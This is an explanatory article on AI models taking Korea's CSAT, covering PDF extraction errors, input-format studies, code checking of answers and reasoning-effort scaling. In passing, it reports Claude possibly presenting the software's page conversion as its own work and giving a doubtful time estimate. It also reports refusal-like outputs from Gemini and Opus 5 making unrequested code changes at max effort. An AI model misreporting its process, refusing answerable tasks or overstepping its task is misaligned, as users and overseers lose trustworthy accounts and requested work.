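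Extracting text from a math exam PDF can lose information needed to answer the questions. One machine-extracted copy of the math paper for the June 2026 mock exam, which 한국교육과정평가원 (KICE) wrote in the same format as the real one, has this problem. In question 1, the copy keeps the multiplication sign, the Korean for "what is the value of", the number of points and the five option numbers, but loses both factors and all five answers. Question 4 asks about limits of a function whose graph appears beside it. The copy keeps the Korean words and "lim →", but loses the function, the points the variable approaches and the graph.

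Text extraction sometimes keeps the characters in a formula but loses their arrangement. Question 1 of the 2026 exam asks for 9^(1/4) × 3^(−1/2). In a text copy of a solution booklet from SN Academy, a private tutoring company, this appears as "9 1 4 × 3− 1 2". A PDF shows an exponent as a smaller, raised digit and a fraction as one digit above another with a line between them. An extractor that writes everything in a row loses those positions. Someone who read the row literally might calculate 914 × 3 − 12 and get 2,730. The correct value is 1, because 9^(1/4) equals 3^(1/2), which cancels 3^(−1/2).

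A good model could probably repair that example, because the options (1, √3, 3, 3√3 and 9) suggest powers of 3. But mathematical skill can't repair the question from the June mock exam, because the numbers are missing. Repairs are riskier in long questions, where a garbled condition may have several plausible readings, each with its own definite answer.

English passages mostly use ordinary fonts, so extraction damages them much less. This may partly explain why all three systems in the newspaper's test did so well in English reading.

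### From page images to figures

An image of the page keeps exponents, fractions and figures where the exam writers put them. The model's vision component divides the image into small patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, which the language model processes along with the text tokens.

Anthropic's software routinely does this conversion. *PDF support (beta)*, an older version of Anthropic's documentation, explains that the system turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text and gives Claude both. Claude may therefore have had the images from the start, along with the garbled text, and described the software's work as its own. Or it may have opened the file with a program, found the text unusable and made the images itself, as AI agents commonly do. *Document Extraction*, Nous Research's documentation for an agent called Hermes, recommends the same fallback for pages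 whose text a program can't extract. Claude's remark fits either explanation, and in both cases the formulas it worked with would have come from the images.

According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the Claude app analyses visual elements only in PDFs of up to 100 pages, and processes longer ones as text. The June mock math paper has 20 pages, so a single exam is well within the limit. If a teacher merged six such papers into one 120-page file, Claude would get the garbled formulas without any figures.

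Images also introduce errors, and Anthropic's *PDF support* warns that reading PDFs has the same limitations as Claude's vision. Small type is an obvious risk. At 150 dots per inch, the resolution in Nous Research's example, the digits of an exponent in 7-point type are about 10 pixels high, and the minus sign before them is only one or two pixels thick. A model that missed the minus sign in the 2026 question would get 9^(1/4) × 3^(1/2) = 3, which is also one of the options.

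Reading figures requires more than recognising characters. A function graph in a PDF is usually a set of curves and lines, with no text to extract except the labels. If the graph jumps at *x* = 1, finding the limit from the left means identifying the branch to the left of the jump and the value it approaches. For a bar chart, text extraction may recover every country name and percentage but not which percentage belongs to which country.

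Perplexity's two blanks, on a chart and a function graph, fit this pattern. It got 44 math questions right, so it must have obtained most of the formulas. Optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters in an image, would produce this kind of result. Some OCR programs handle equations and tables well but don't interpret the curves in a graph.

Claude answered both questions that Perplexity left blank. If Claude had worked only from extracted text, it would probably have had to guess, with a one-in-five chance of getting the English question right. Its results support its statement that it looked at the pages, unless it found the answers elsewhere.

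### The same math questions in three forms

In November 2025, Pyeon and colleagues used the 2026 math exam to test how much the input format matters. Six annotators and a reviewer prepared all 46 questions within two hours of their release. They typed the text by hand and wrote the formulas in LaTeX, a notation that marks exponents and fractions explicitly. They also cropped an image of each question and a separate image of each figure.

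The group gave the questions to 24 models, all released before the exam, in three input forms: typed text with no figures, an image of the whole question, and typed text with the figure attached. For each form, it wrote the instructions in both Korean and English. The questions stayed in Korean, and under the English instructions the model had to translate them first. Only 14 models accepted images, so there were 104 combinations of model, input form and language.

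Five of the 104 produced full marks. Four were from GPT-5 Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for programming. It got full marks on all three input forms with Korean instructions, and on text with figures when the instructions were in English. GPT-5 got the fifth, from images with English instructions. The scores below are for Korean instructions and match the percentage of the 46 questions that each model answered correctly, so 97.8 means one mistake.

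| Model | Typed text | Image of question | Text with figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.8 | 52.2 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.4 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 80.4 | 67.4 | 82.6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 |

All three Claude models did worse when given only images instead of typed text. With Korean instructions, each answered 37 questions correctly from typed text, but with images Sonnet got 33, Opus 32 and Haiku 31. With English instructions, Opus fell from 35 to 26. xAI's Grok 4 fell much further, from 45 to 24. It had solved nearly all the same problems from typed text, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain most of those mistakes.

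The models that did badly with images must have had trouble mainly with the words and formulas in them, because missing information from the figures can't explain the low scores. Only eight of the 46 questions had a figure, and the text apparently contained the same information, since GPT-5 Codex got full marks from text alone. Attaching the figures changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 percent across the models.

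Pyeon and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their abstract, which says that models consistently did better with text than with images. With Korean instructions, eight of the 14 models did better with text, five (including both of Google's Gemini models) did better with images, and one scored the same on both. So working from images lowered only some models' scores, and some leading models had already overcome this weakness by late 2025.

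The language of the instructions had no consistent effect either. With typed text, 12 models did better with English instructions, nine did better with Korean and three scored the same. Most differences were a few questions, though MiniMax M2 got 45 right with English instructions and 38 with Korean.

The Claude scores probably understate what those models could do, because the models probably ran without extended thinking, the mode in which they write long reasoning before answering. At the prices in the study, the cost of each Claude run on typed Korean text covers at most about 1,000 to 1,200 output tokens per question, compared with up to 3,800 for GPT-5 and 7,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.5 Haiku needed 4 minutes and 42 seconds for all 46 questions, so Opus 5.5's estimate of less than five minutes for 74 questions, a year later, is plausible.

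Typed text removes most of the reading problem, so most of the remaining mistakes are mathematical. With typed text and Korean instructions, the 24 models averaged 77.7 in calculus, 79.2 in geometry, 83.9 in the common section and 84.7 in probability and statistics. They averaged between 93 and 97 on questions worth 2 or 3 points, but 71 on four-point questions. They also averaged 68 on questions that require a numerical answer, compared with 91 on multiple choice. Much of that gap reflects difficulty, because many of the hardest questions require a numerical answer.

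Pyeon and colleagues also tested GPT-5 alone, combining four levels of reasoning effort with three lengths of visible explanation. Raising the effort from minimal to high increased the score from 82.6 to 100, or from 38 correct answers to 46, but used four to five times as many tokens. The length of the explanation made almost no difference. They report that token use rose from about 60 per question to between 240 and 268, which is far too low to match their cost figures. The numbers do fit if they are thousands of tokens for the whole exam. GPT-5's ordinary run on typed Korean text cost $1.74, enough for about 174,000 output tokens.

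### When the figure contains the data

Ga and Chang (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, ran a similar comparison in a subject where figures matter more. They used the Earth Science I section of the 2025 exam, which has 20 multiple-choice questions worth 50 points, many about graphs, maps and diagrams. They tested the versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro available in May 2025, so the scores below come from models about a year and a half older than Claude Opus 5.5.

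| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of whole pages | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Separate image for each question | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| Typed text with figures attached | 10 | 11 | 34 |

Random guessing would earn 10 points on average. Two of the models scored lower than that when given whole pages, and their explanations show how badly they had misread the questions. GPT-4o mistook a question about the spectra of galaxies for one about meteorites. Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a question about the melting of rock for one about rock salt, and gave a plausible explanation of how rock salt melts.

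The design separates reading errors from reasoning errors by giving the same model the same questions in different formats. If a model gets a question wrong from a full page but right from a cropped image, it probably knew enough to answer but failed to find or read the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14 points when Ga and Chang cropped the questions for it. It gained another six when they typed the text, so it no longer had to recognise characters. The 16 points it still lost must have come from misreading the figures or from faulty reasoning.

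Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-point gain when given typed text instead of cropped images is the net result of five new correct answers and three new mistakes, on questions 8, 17 and 18. The models ran on default settings, which include some randomness, so a difference this small could be chance. The effect of cropping is more convincing, with seven new correct answers and one new mistake.

Ga and Chang classified the 36 wrong answers that the three models gave under the best conditions, with typed text. They split answers with two kinds of error evenly between the categories. Misread graphs and diagrams accounted for 15.5 of the 36, or 43 percent, and faulty reasoning for nine. The rest came from misapplied concepts and invented or irrelevant facts. In question 9, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the thin and thick lines in a graph of wind speeds. In question 17, it had to identify three components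 of the universe from a table, but it simply assumed that one of them was dark energy.

The 43 percent is a rough estimate. The classification relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Ga and Chang also used Gemini to help draft the categories, and their detailed lists of errors don't quite match their totals. But the examples clearly show that models could still misread a figure when the surrounding text was perfect.

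Gemini 2.5 Pro got 43 of 46 math questions right in Pyeon and colleagues' test with text and figures, but only 14 of 20 in earth science with the same kind of input. The different subjects, and possibly slightly different model versions, may explain some of the gap. But part of it probably comes from the figures, which repeated the text in the 2026 math exam but contained essential data in earth science. So Claude's full marks in math and English are only limited evidence of how well it would read a science exam.

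Claude's input was, however, harder to work with than that in Pyeon and colleagues' image test, where models received one cropped question at a time. The reporter gave Claude complete PDFs, so it had to find the boundaries between questions itself. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost many points because of this difficulty alone.

### Checking an answer with code

Claude said it used Python to check two questions, numbers 28 and 30 in probability and statistics, which involved many possible combinations. Question 28 tests combinations with repetition and question 30 tests conditional probability, according to the exam writers' briefing as reported in HeadTopics' *2027학년도 수능 수학 출제본부, 교육과정 핵심 개념 평가 강조*.

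A simple problem of the first type is to count the ways to choose non-negative integers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* so that *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 10 and *a* and *b* differ. This is the same as counting the ways to put ten identical balls into four boxes, with different numbers in the first two.

Without the condition on *a* and *b*, each solution corresponds to a row of ten balls with three dividers separating the boxes. The row has 13 places, and choosing three of them for the dividers gives 13 × 12 × 11 / 6 = 286 solutions.

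Some of these have *a* = *b* and don't count. For them, *c* + *d* = 10 − 2*a*, where *a* can be any integer from 0 to 5. Each value of *a* leaves 11 − 2*a* choices for *c* and *d*, so there are 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 36 solutions to exclude. The answer is 286 − 36 = 250.

A program can get there without any of this. Each of the four numbers must be between 0 and 10, so there are 11^4 = 14,641 combinations to try:

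```python
from itertools import product

count = 0
for a, b, c, d in product(range(11), repeat=4):
    if a + b + c + d == 10 and a != b:
        count += 1

print(count)  # 250
```

This would be impractical by hand, but a computer does it in a fraction of a second. The program doesn't use the formula for dividers or the subtraction, so a mistake in either would make its result differ from the model's. For example, if the model's solution didn't account for the fact that *a* and *b* can both be 0, it would subtract 25 instead of 36 and get 261, while the program would still print 250.

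If the two results don't match, either could be wrong, because programs have mistakes too. In Python, `range(10)` stops at 9, so using it instead of `range(11)` would leave out the two solutions in which *a* or *b* is 10, and the program would print 248. The model would then have to check both its reasoning and its code for the error.

The check misses any mistake that affects both methods equally, and the most likely one is misreading the question. If the condition *a* ≠ *b* disappeared when the PDF was garbled, the formula and a program written from the same garbled text would both give 286, which is the answer to a different question. In a multiple-choice question like number 28, the model might notice the mistake if 286 weren't among the options, but question 30 requires a number and has no options to check against.

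A program can also get a conditional probability wrong by counting cases that aren't equally likely. With two dice, it can count the 36 possible rolls because they are equally likely. If it treated the 11 possible totals as equally likely, it would give a total of 12 a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/36. If the model made the same assumption in its written solution, the program would confirm the wrong answer.

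Listing every possibility also works only when their number is limited. The coefficients of the cubic in question 21, for example, could be any real numbers. A program could still test whether a proposed cubic meets the conditions, or use algebra software to solve the equations. For a misread question, though, the useful check is to transcribe it again from the page image and compare the two versions before calculating anything.

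## What does more reasoning buy, and do models find hard what students find hard?

Once a model has read a question correctly, its chance of solving it depends heavily on how much it writes before answering. Park and colleagues at the internet company Naver and the university KAIST measured this in June 2026 with KCSAT-ML, their collection of 664 CSAT math questions from the 2014 to 2025 exams. For 339 of the questions, they also had the human error rate, the share of candidates who got the question wrong, so they could check whether reasoning helps most on the questions students find hardest.

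These error rates come from EBSi, which collects answers from a large share of candidates right after each exam and releases the rates for the three- and four-point questions. The paper calls them official, but KICE doesn't publish them. KoNET, an earlier dataset that two of the same researchers described in *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (2025), had such rates for only 21 math questions.

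The 339 questions are harder than a normal exam, since 263 are worth four points and none are worth two. Park and colleagues call 148 of the questions easy (missed by up to 50 percent of candidates), 113 medium (51 to 75 percent) and 78 hard (76 percent or more).

On the real exams, 203 of the 339 questions were multiple choice. The researchers removed the options, so a model had to produce an answer such as √55 itself instead of picking it from a list of five. GPT-5 then compared each final answer with the correct one, because a model may write 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. On about 70,000 runs that a simple rule could also grade, GPT-5 and the rule agreed 99.3 percent of the time.

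Each model answered under at least two conditions. In the first, the prompt allowed only the final answer. In the second, the model could reason, usually in a special mode or at a higher effort setting.

| Model | Answer only (% correct) | With reasoning (% correct) | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 87.6 | 7 and 3,617 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8 | 93.2 | 13 and 6,587 |
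| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4 (low) | 99.4 (high) | 23 and 6,913 |

Gemini's score of 37.4 is unreliable because many of its answer-only outputs resembled refusals. It scored 83.8 at the same low setting when allowed to show its work. Its 99.4 at the high setting is equivalent to missing two of 339 questions.

Of the 74 points Claude Opus 4.5 gained, 31 came from ordinary written working, without its thinking mode. With the mode off and a prompt that simply asked it to solve the problem, it wrote 736 tokens per question and scored 44.5.

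### Why answering at once fails

Suppose the function *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + *ax*² + *bx* + 3 has a local maximum at *x* = 1 and a local minimum at *x* = 3, and we need to find *f*(4). The derivative, 3*x*² + 2*ax* + *b*, must be zero at 1 and 3, so it equals 3(*x* − 1)(*x* − 3), or 3*x*² − 12*x* + 9. Matching the coefficients gives *a* = −6 and *b* = 9. Then *f*(4) = 64 − 96 + 36 + 3 = 7.

Each step in a solution needs the result of the one before. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must write "7" straight away has to complete every step in one pass. It may manage this when the solution is short, but the last questions in a CSAT paper require much longer solutions, often with several cases to consider, and the model doesn't have enough layers to complete them.

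If it writes "*a* = −6 and *b* = 9" first, a later pass has only the substitution left to do.

Reasoning helps less on tests whose questions take fewer steps to solve. On MathVista, a set of math questions about pictures, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.3 to 79.4 percent. On KCSAT-ML, it raised the same model from 11.1 to 86.7. Some of that difference comes from the low starting score on KCSAT-ML, which left much more room to improve.

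### Each extra token buys less

Park and colleagues ran several models at more than one effort setting. Most of the improvement came at the first of them.

| Model | Answer only | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7 | 82.9 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8 | 73.7 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.0 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.2 | 29.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |

When its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, GPT-5.1 wrote about 2,000 more tokens per question and gained 16.3 points, or roughly 8 points per thousand tokens. From medium to high, it wrote another 2,650 tokens per question and gained only 3.2 points, or 1.2 per thousand. The smaller GPT-5 mini still gained 9.4 points on that last step because it had more questions left to solve. But more reasoning doesn't fully make up for a model's small size. GPT-5 nano at high effort wrote 13,079 tokens per question,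 more than six times as many as GPT-5 at low effort, and scored 22 points lower.

The paper reports that a correct answer costs 6.4 cents with GPT-5.1, 7.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude figure seems too low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* lists a price of $25 per million output tokens. At that price, 3,617 tokens cost 9 cents, before counting the cost of wrong answers.

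### Where the reasoning helps

With reasoning on, models wrote about 102 more tokens for each additional percentage point in the human error rate. On this estimate, a question that 90 percent of candidates missed would get about 7,100 more tokens than one that 20 percent missed, which would cost an extra 14 cents at Opus 5.5's prices. The correlation between human error rate and output length is 0.59, so error rates account for about a third of the variation in length. Without reasoning, outputs were about equally short on easy and hard questions, while accuracy fell.

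The additional tokens didn't bring proportionate gains. Park and colleagues found that reasoning helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Some models already answer easy questions correctly without it, and many still fail the hardest ones when they use it.

The peak is shallow, however. Across models, average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 83.0 percent on easy questions, from 32.5 to 69.7 on medium ones and from 25.3 to 58.6 on hard ones. Those are gains of about 37, 37 and 33 points. Among the 136 questions that never had options, the gains were 35, 38.5 and 33. (The starting averages are higher than the answer-only scores above, presumably because some models' low-budget runs already included a good deal of reasoning.)

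The benefit of reasoning is clearest on the hardest questions. On the 2022 exam, 96.4 percent of candidates missed question 30 in probability and statistics, whose answer is 191. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 13 when it had to reply at once. A reasoning version a quarter of its size wrote about 9,600 tokens and got 191 in all five runs.

Of the 23 questions with human error rates of at least 93 percent, the large model solved none without reasoning, and the small model solved nine with it. Park and colleagues call this anti-scaling because the smaller model did better, but the comparison changes both model size and reasoning. When the standard version of each model worked through the problems, the larger solved nine and the smaller six, so size still appears to help when both models can reason. On the easier half of the questions, size helped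 more than reasoning did, and the small model didn't match the large one even with long reasoning.

### Losing easy questions by overthinking

More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The answer to question 24 in one version of the 2019 exam is 4, and 37.7 percent of candidates got it wrong. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got it right in 576 tokens. With more reasoning, it wrote derivations of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and got it wrong in all five runs, answering 4√13 or 16. On a textbook question about a geometric series, the same model wrote around 32,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer.

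A longer derivation has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is 99 percent reliable and the model checks nothing, a ten-step solution is correct 90 percent of the time and a fifty-step one only 61 percent. Checking can fix many of these errors, but a model may also replace a simple method that works with an advanced one it handles less well. On a three-point question from 2017 that only 24 percent of candidates had missed, Naver's HyperCLOVA X Think used about 3,200 tokens and brought in the Lambert W function, which is well outside the school curriculum.

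Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of candidates missed, Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning lost 11 that it had usually got right without it. Another Qwen model lost seven and GPT-OSS-120B lost four. But both Qwen models' reasoning versions were trained separately. When Park and colleagues kept the same version and changed only the prompt, each Qwen model lost three. Overthinking itself therefore made these models lose between 1 and 2 percent of the easier questions, far less than they gained from reasoning on other questions.

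GPT-OSS-120B is an exception to that last point, because its overall score fell from 74.9 to 67.6 with more reasoning. Losing four questions would account for only about one of those seven points, so it must have done worse on harder questions too.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Models tend to do worse on the questions that students find hard, but the relationship is weak. Students' error rates explain 27 percent of the variation in average model accuracy across questions without reasoning, and 18 percent with it. KICE's point values explain less, 15 and 5 percent, which is unsurprising because most of the questions are worth four points.

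Park and colleagues also tested how much variation each of five signals explains beyond the other four. With reasoning on, human error rates explained an additional 11 percentage points, the length of the question's text nine, and whether the question had a figure only about one. Long questions seem to cause models trouble beyond whatever makes them hard for students, perhaps because they contain more conditions to keep track of.

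The relation also depends on how good the model is. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to its error rate on each question against the human error rate. A slope of 1 would mean that when the human error rate rises by 10 points, the model's does too. For a Qwen model with only two billion parameters, reasoning doubled the slope from 0.44 to 0.88. Without reasoning it failed almost everything, so difficulty hardly mattered, and with reasoning it began to solve the easier questions. For strong models, reasoning lowered the slope, from 0.81 to 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro's slope was 0.01 with reasoning, but it had only two misses in 339, so there were almost no errors to compare with the human ones.

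(The slopes are more trustworthy than the lines' published intercepts. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, slope and intercept together would give a negative error rate on most of the questions.)

### Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain

Two models with the same score can still owe it to different questions. To capture this, Park and colleagues introduce a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). It starts from the share of questions in a tier on which the model's error rate is higher than the students', leaving out ties. Call this share *H* for the hard tier and *E* for the easy tier. Then:

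DRG = (*H* without reasoning − *H* with reasoning) − (*E* without reasoning − *E* with reasoning)

Suppose a model does worse than students on 0.8 of the hard questions without reasoning and 0.2 with it, and on 0.6 of the easy questions without reasoning and 0.2 with it. DRG is (0.8 − 0.2) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which the paper would write as +20 percentage points. A positive value means that reasoning helped the model catch up with students more on hard questions than on easy ones, and a negative value means the opposite.

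The DRG formula measures a change, not where the remaining errors are. It therefore doesn't support the caption of the paper's first figure, which describes a model with a DRG of +18 as failing where people also fail, and one with −4 as failing on questions people find easy. In the example above, the model ends up behind students on 0.2 of the questions in both tiers, yet its DRG is positive.

The caption's numbers match GPT-5.1 (+18.0) and GPT-5 (−4.0), which scored 93.2 and 94.1 at high effort. This pair illustrates the paper's main point well, that models with nearly equal scores can improve in different ways. A second example is weaker because the paper describes Claude Sonnet 4 (−4.0) and Sonnet 4.5 (+24.3) as comparable in accuracy, but its full results give them 31.9 and 49.3.

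Across 22 model families, DRG correlated only modestly with the final score (0.34). It also changed little as reasoning effort increased, with a correlation of 0.94 between its values at the lowest and highest settings. A higher setting raised the score without much changing which tier benefited more.

DRG makes it easy for a model to beat students on hard questions. One correct answer in five runs is enough if 95 percent of candidates missed the question, whereas one wrong answer in five puts the model behind if only 10 percent missed it. The measure also depends on what counts as "without reasoning". For the eight families where the researchers had switched to a separately trained reasoning version, they recalculated DRG with the version held fixed. Three families moved to a different category, and one went from +0.8 to −16.6. Differences of a few points between models probably mean little.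 A model's remaining errors in each tier are a better guide than DRG to which of its answers to double-check.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

All 664 questions were public before the models were tested. Park and colleagues checked for contamination mainly with GPT-5, whose training data ends around September 2024, two months before the 2025 exam. They looked for a drop in scores on that exam and compared how much reasoning helped across years. A model that had memorized old answers could give them without reasoning, so reasoning should help less on old exams than on the new one, but they found no such pattern.

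The very low answer-only scores also suggest that GPT-5 had not memorized the final answers. If it had, it would have got more than 7.7 percent right when told to write only the answer.

The check can't rule out that a model has memorized worked solutions and reproduces them only when it has room to write, a possibility acknowledged in the paper. The comparison also relies on a single exam after GPT-5's cutoff, and there is no such exam for Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data runs to August 2025. Its 87.6 percent comes entirely from questions that were public while Anthropic was still gathering data.

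The human side of the comparison is limited too, because students had answer options on 203 of the questions and the models didn't. With guessing, even a multiple-choice question that nobody can solve should have an error rate of only about 80 percent. This helps explain why 69 of the 78 hard questions had always required a written answer. Those 69 were identical for students and models, so the hard tier's results are the most comparable in the study.

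Error rates also reflect things other than mathematical difficulty. Question 30 comes at the end of a 100-minute exam, so some candidates presumably never reach it. The calculus rates cover only candidates who chose calculus, who may be stronger than those who chose probability and statistics.

### What this implies for Claude at High

The newest Opus model in KCSAT-ML is Opus 4.5, so the study is only indirect evidence of how the High setting affected Opus 5.5's performance on the 2027 exam.

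The two strongest OpenAI models with three reasoning settings gained about 3 points going from medium to high. On 46 questions, that would be one or two more correct answers, and probably fewer, because a complete exam includes many questions easier than those in the study. GPT-5 gained eight questions on the 2026 paper going from minimal to high, so that result doesn't show how much the step from medium to high adds.

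A small gain in accuracy matters more when the result is a perfect score. Raising accuracy per question from 97 to 99 percent would raise the chance of getting all 46 questions right from 25 to 63 percent. Claude might well have scored almost as high at medium, its default setting, but with a noticeably smaller chance of full marks.

Anthropic's figures suggest that Opus 5.5 needs less effort than Opus 5. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* reports that, at medium effort, the model matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work, and that it comes close at low effort on several coding tests. The guide also reports that Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting read values from dense charts more accurately than Opus 5 at its highest, which is relevant to an exam with graphs. The technology chief of Deloitte Consulting, a customer, told Help Net Security that Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting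 caught 72 percent of known bugs in code reviews, compared with 56 percent for Opus 5 at high effort.

None of these results is from a math exam. The reasoning settings also aren't equivalent across models, so "High" for Opus 5.5 is not the same amount of reasoning as "high" for GPT-5.1 or Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level.

No one can properly repeat the answer-only condition on Opus 5.5 either, because requests to turn thinking off return an error, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. A prompt that demands only the answer would not solve the problem, because the model could still reason first. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1 percent in KCSAT-ML's answer-only condition with an average of three output tokens, almost certainly because it reasoned in tokens that the count left out.

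A higher effort setting also makes Claude read and verify more, though it usually stops once it has found an answer, according to Anthropic's explanation as relayed by 吳 (2026) in *不是最大模型就最好！Claude官方公開省Token秘訣 Fable、Sonnet最佳分工曝光*. Anthropic says it also works to prevent overthinking. On two questions, Claude reported running a program to confirm a count, which is the kind of extra work a higher setting encourages. Clubic's *Claude : quel modèle et quel taux d'effort, pour quel usage concret ?* (2026) recommends starting Opus 5.5 at medium and switching to high if the result is disappointing.

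The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5's scores fell at max effort on some coding benchmarks. The developer explained that in one of them, the model had started rewriting code around the part it was supposed to fix, and the benchmark counts unrequested changes as errors. That wouldn't hurt a CSAT score, where only the final answer counts, but max effort would still cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* found that Opus 5.5 at max effort used 260 million output tokens on its set of tests, about three times the median for comparable models.

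These token counts also make Claude's estimate of less than five minutes look doubtful. Opus 4.5 averaged 3,617 tokens per question with reasoning. Even if we halve that because a full exam includes easier questions, 46 math questions would take about 83,000 tokens. Finishing in five minutes would require 277 tokens per second, which is very fast for a large model working on one question after another. Either Opus 5.5 used much less reasoning than Opus 4.5 would have, or it took longer than it estimated. The reporter could have checked by timing the math paper at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

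## How did AI systems go from failing the CSAT to full marks?

The chatbots of 2023 answered without a separate reasoning stage, and they failed CSAT math. A group at Yonsei University in Seoul, led by engineering professor Kim Si-ho, has the longest record of testing AI systems on the exam. In 2023, the group gave that year's math section to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 17 out of 100, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS (2025). It got six questions right, all in the common section, compared with about four expected from random guessing.

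GPT-3.5 did far better in English. SBS reported a score of 82 points, with 14 of 16 listening questions and 13 of 17 reading questions correct. The 82 is apparently a percentage, since 27 out of 33 is 82 percent and 27 correct answers are worth at most 81 points on the exam. The group seems to have left out about a quarter of the English paper.

In January 2024, Kim's group and a company called Anna published results for GPT-4. On the 2023 exam, it scored more than 80 in English but only 48 percent in both Korean and math, according to the news site OhmyNews (오마이뉴스, 2026). On the harder 2024 exam, its Korean score rose by six points, while math fell by five and English by nine. Kim told the site that scores at that level could not have got a student into a four-year university in Seoul.

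The group supplied the exam papers as PDFs and typed in the tables by hand, but Kim still thinks GPT-4 scored low in Korean because it misunderstood tables and boxed text.

*Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (KoNET) reports how newer models did on the same 2024 exam when given images of the questions. GPT-4o did best, with 66.1 percent across all subjects, which 오마이뉴스 equates to Level 3 or 4. Other leading models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower, down to the low 50s. KoNET also includes the equivalency exam for people without a high school diploma, on which the best models scored above 90 percent. Apparently, they could handle much of the school material and lost marks on the harder questions.

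### o1-preview and the Korean section

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Two months later, the Korean start-up MarkerAI gave it the Korean section of the 2025 exam. According to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Solves Korean CSAT in 35 Minutes and Achieves 'Top Grade'*, it scored 97, got 44 of the 45 questions right, and took 35 of the 80 minutes students have. It missed question 8, about two passages on modernization, which 81.5 percent of candidates also got wrong.

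GPT-4o scored 75 on the same paper, and GPT-3.5 scored 16, less than the 20 points that guessing would earn on average. So a model could get nearly everything right in the Korean section a year before the late-2025 tests that found AI weak in Korean.

o1-preview scored 88 on the 2024 exam and 97 on the 2025 exam. The newspaper describes this as improvement within a year, but the model was only two months old. GPT-4o also gained ten points, from 65 to 75, so the 2025 exam was probably just easier for these models.

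minsing-jin's *o1-preview Achieves 97 Points on the 2025 Korean CSAT Language Section* explains that MarkerAI gave the models text extracted from the PDFs, with written descriptions in place of tables and images. This was necessary because o1-preview couldn't accept images. The full version of o1, which could, came out on 5 December 2024, after the exam.

### Why the results of late 2025 disagree

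The day after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a newspaper entered the 2025 exam into the chatbot, and it scored 95 in Korean, 92 in English and 82 in math with calculus (The Asia Business Daily's *Korean and English Grade 1, Mathematics Grade 2... GPT-5's 2025 CSAT Results*). These scores would have earned Level 1 in Korean and English and Level 2 in math.

Three months later, Kim Si-ho's group reported much more uneven results. It gave the new 2026 exam to the free versions of four chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity and DeepSeek. The group typed the math questions in LaTeX, supplied tables and pictures as PDFs, and provided scripts for the listening questions. It banned web searches, but Perplexity still ran them.

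In math, ChatGPT scored 96 with the probability and statistics elective, 92 with calculus and 84 with geometry. It got 86 in English, just below Level 1, on a paper that most students also found hard. In Korean it got only 53 with the speech and composition elective and 37 with language and media. DeepSeek did better in languages than in math, with 93 in English, a little over 70 in Korean and a math score so low that SBS suspected it had guessed. In Physics I, ChatGPT scored 19 out of 50 and the others scored between 10 and 17, while guessing earns 10 on average. Lim Sung-ho, who heads the tutoring company Jongno, thought none of the chatbots could realistically get into a university in Seoul.

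In December, a group at Sogang University led by the mathematician Kim Jon-lark published a comparison in which foreign AI models scored much higher than Korean ones. The five foreign models scored between 76 and 92 out of 100, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean AI models lag behind overseas rivals even in domestic exam math* (2025). Of the five Korean models, Upstage's Solar Pro-2 scored 58, most of the others scored in the 20s, and NCsoft's small Llama Varco 8B scored 2.

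The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Yonsei found weaknesses in Korean and physics, while Sogang tested only math, where Yonsei had also found ChatGPT strong. The article lists Korean history and literature among Sogang's subjects, but this is probably a mistranslation of the common math section.

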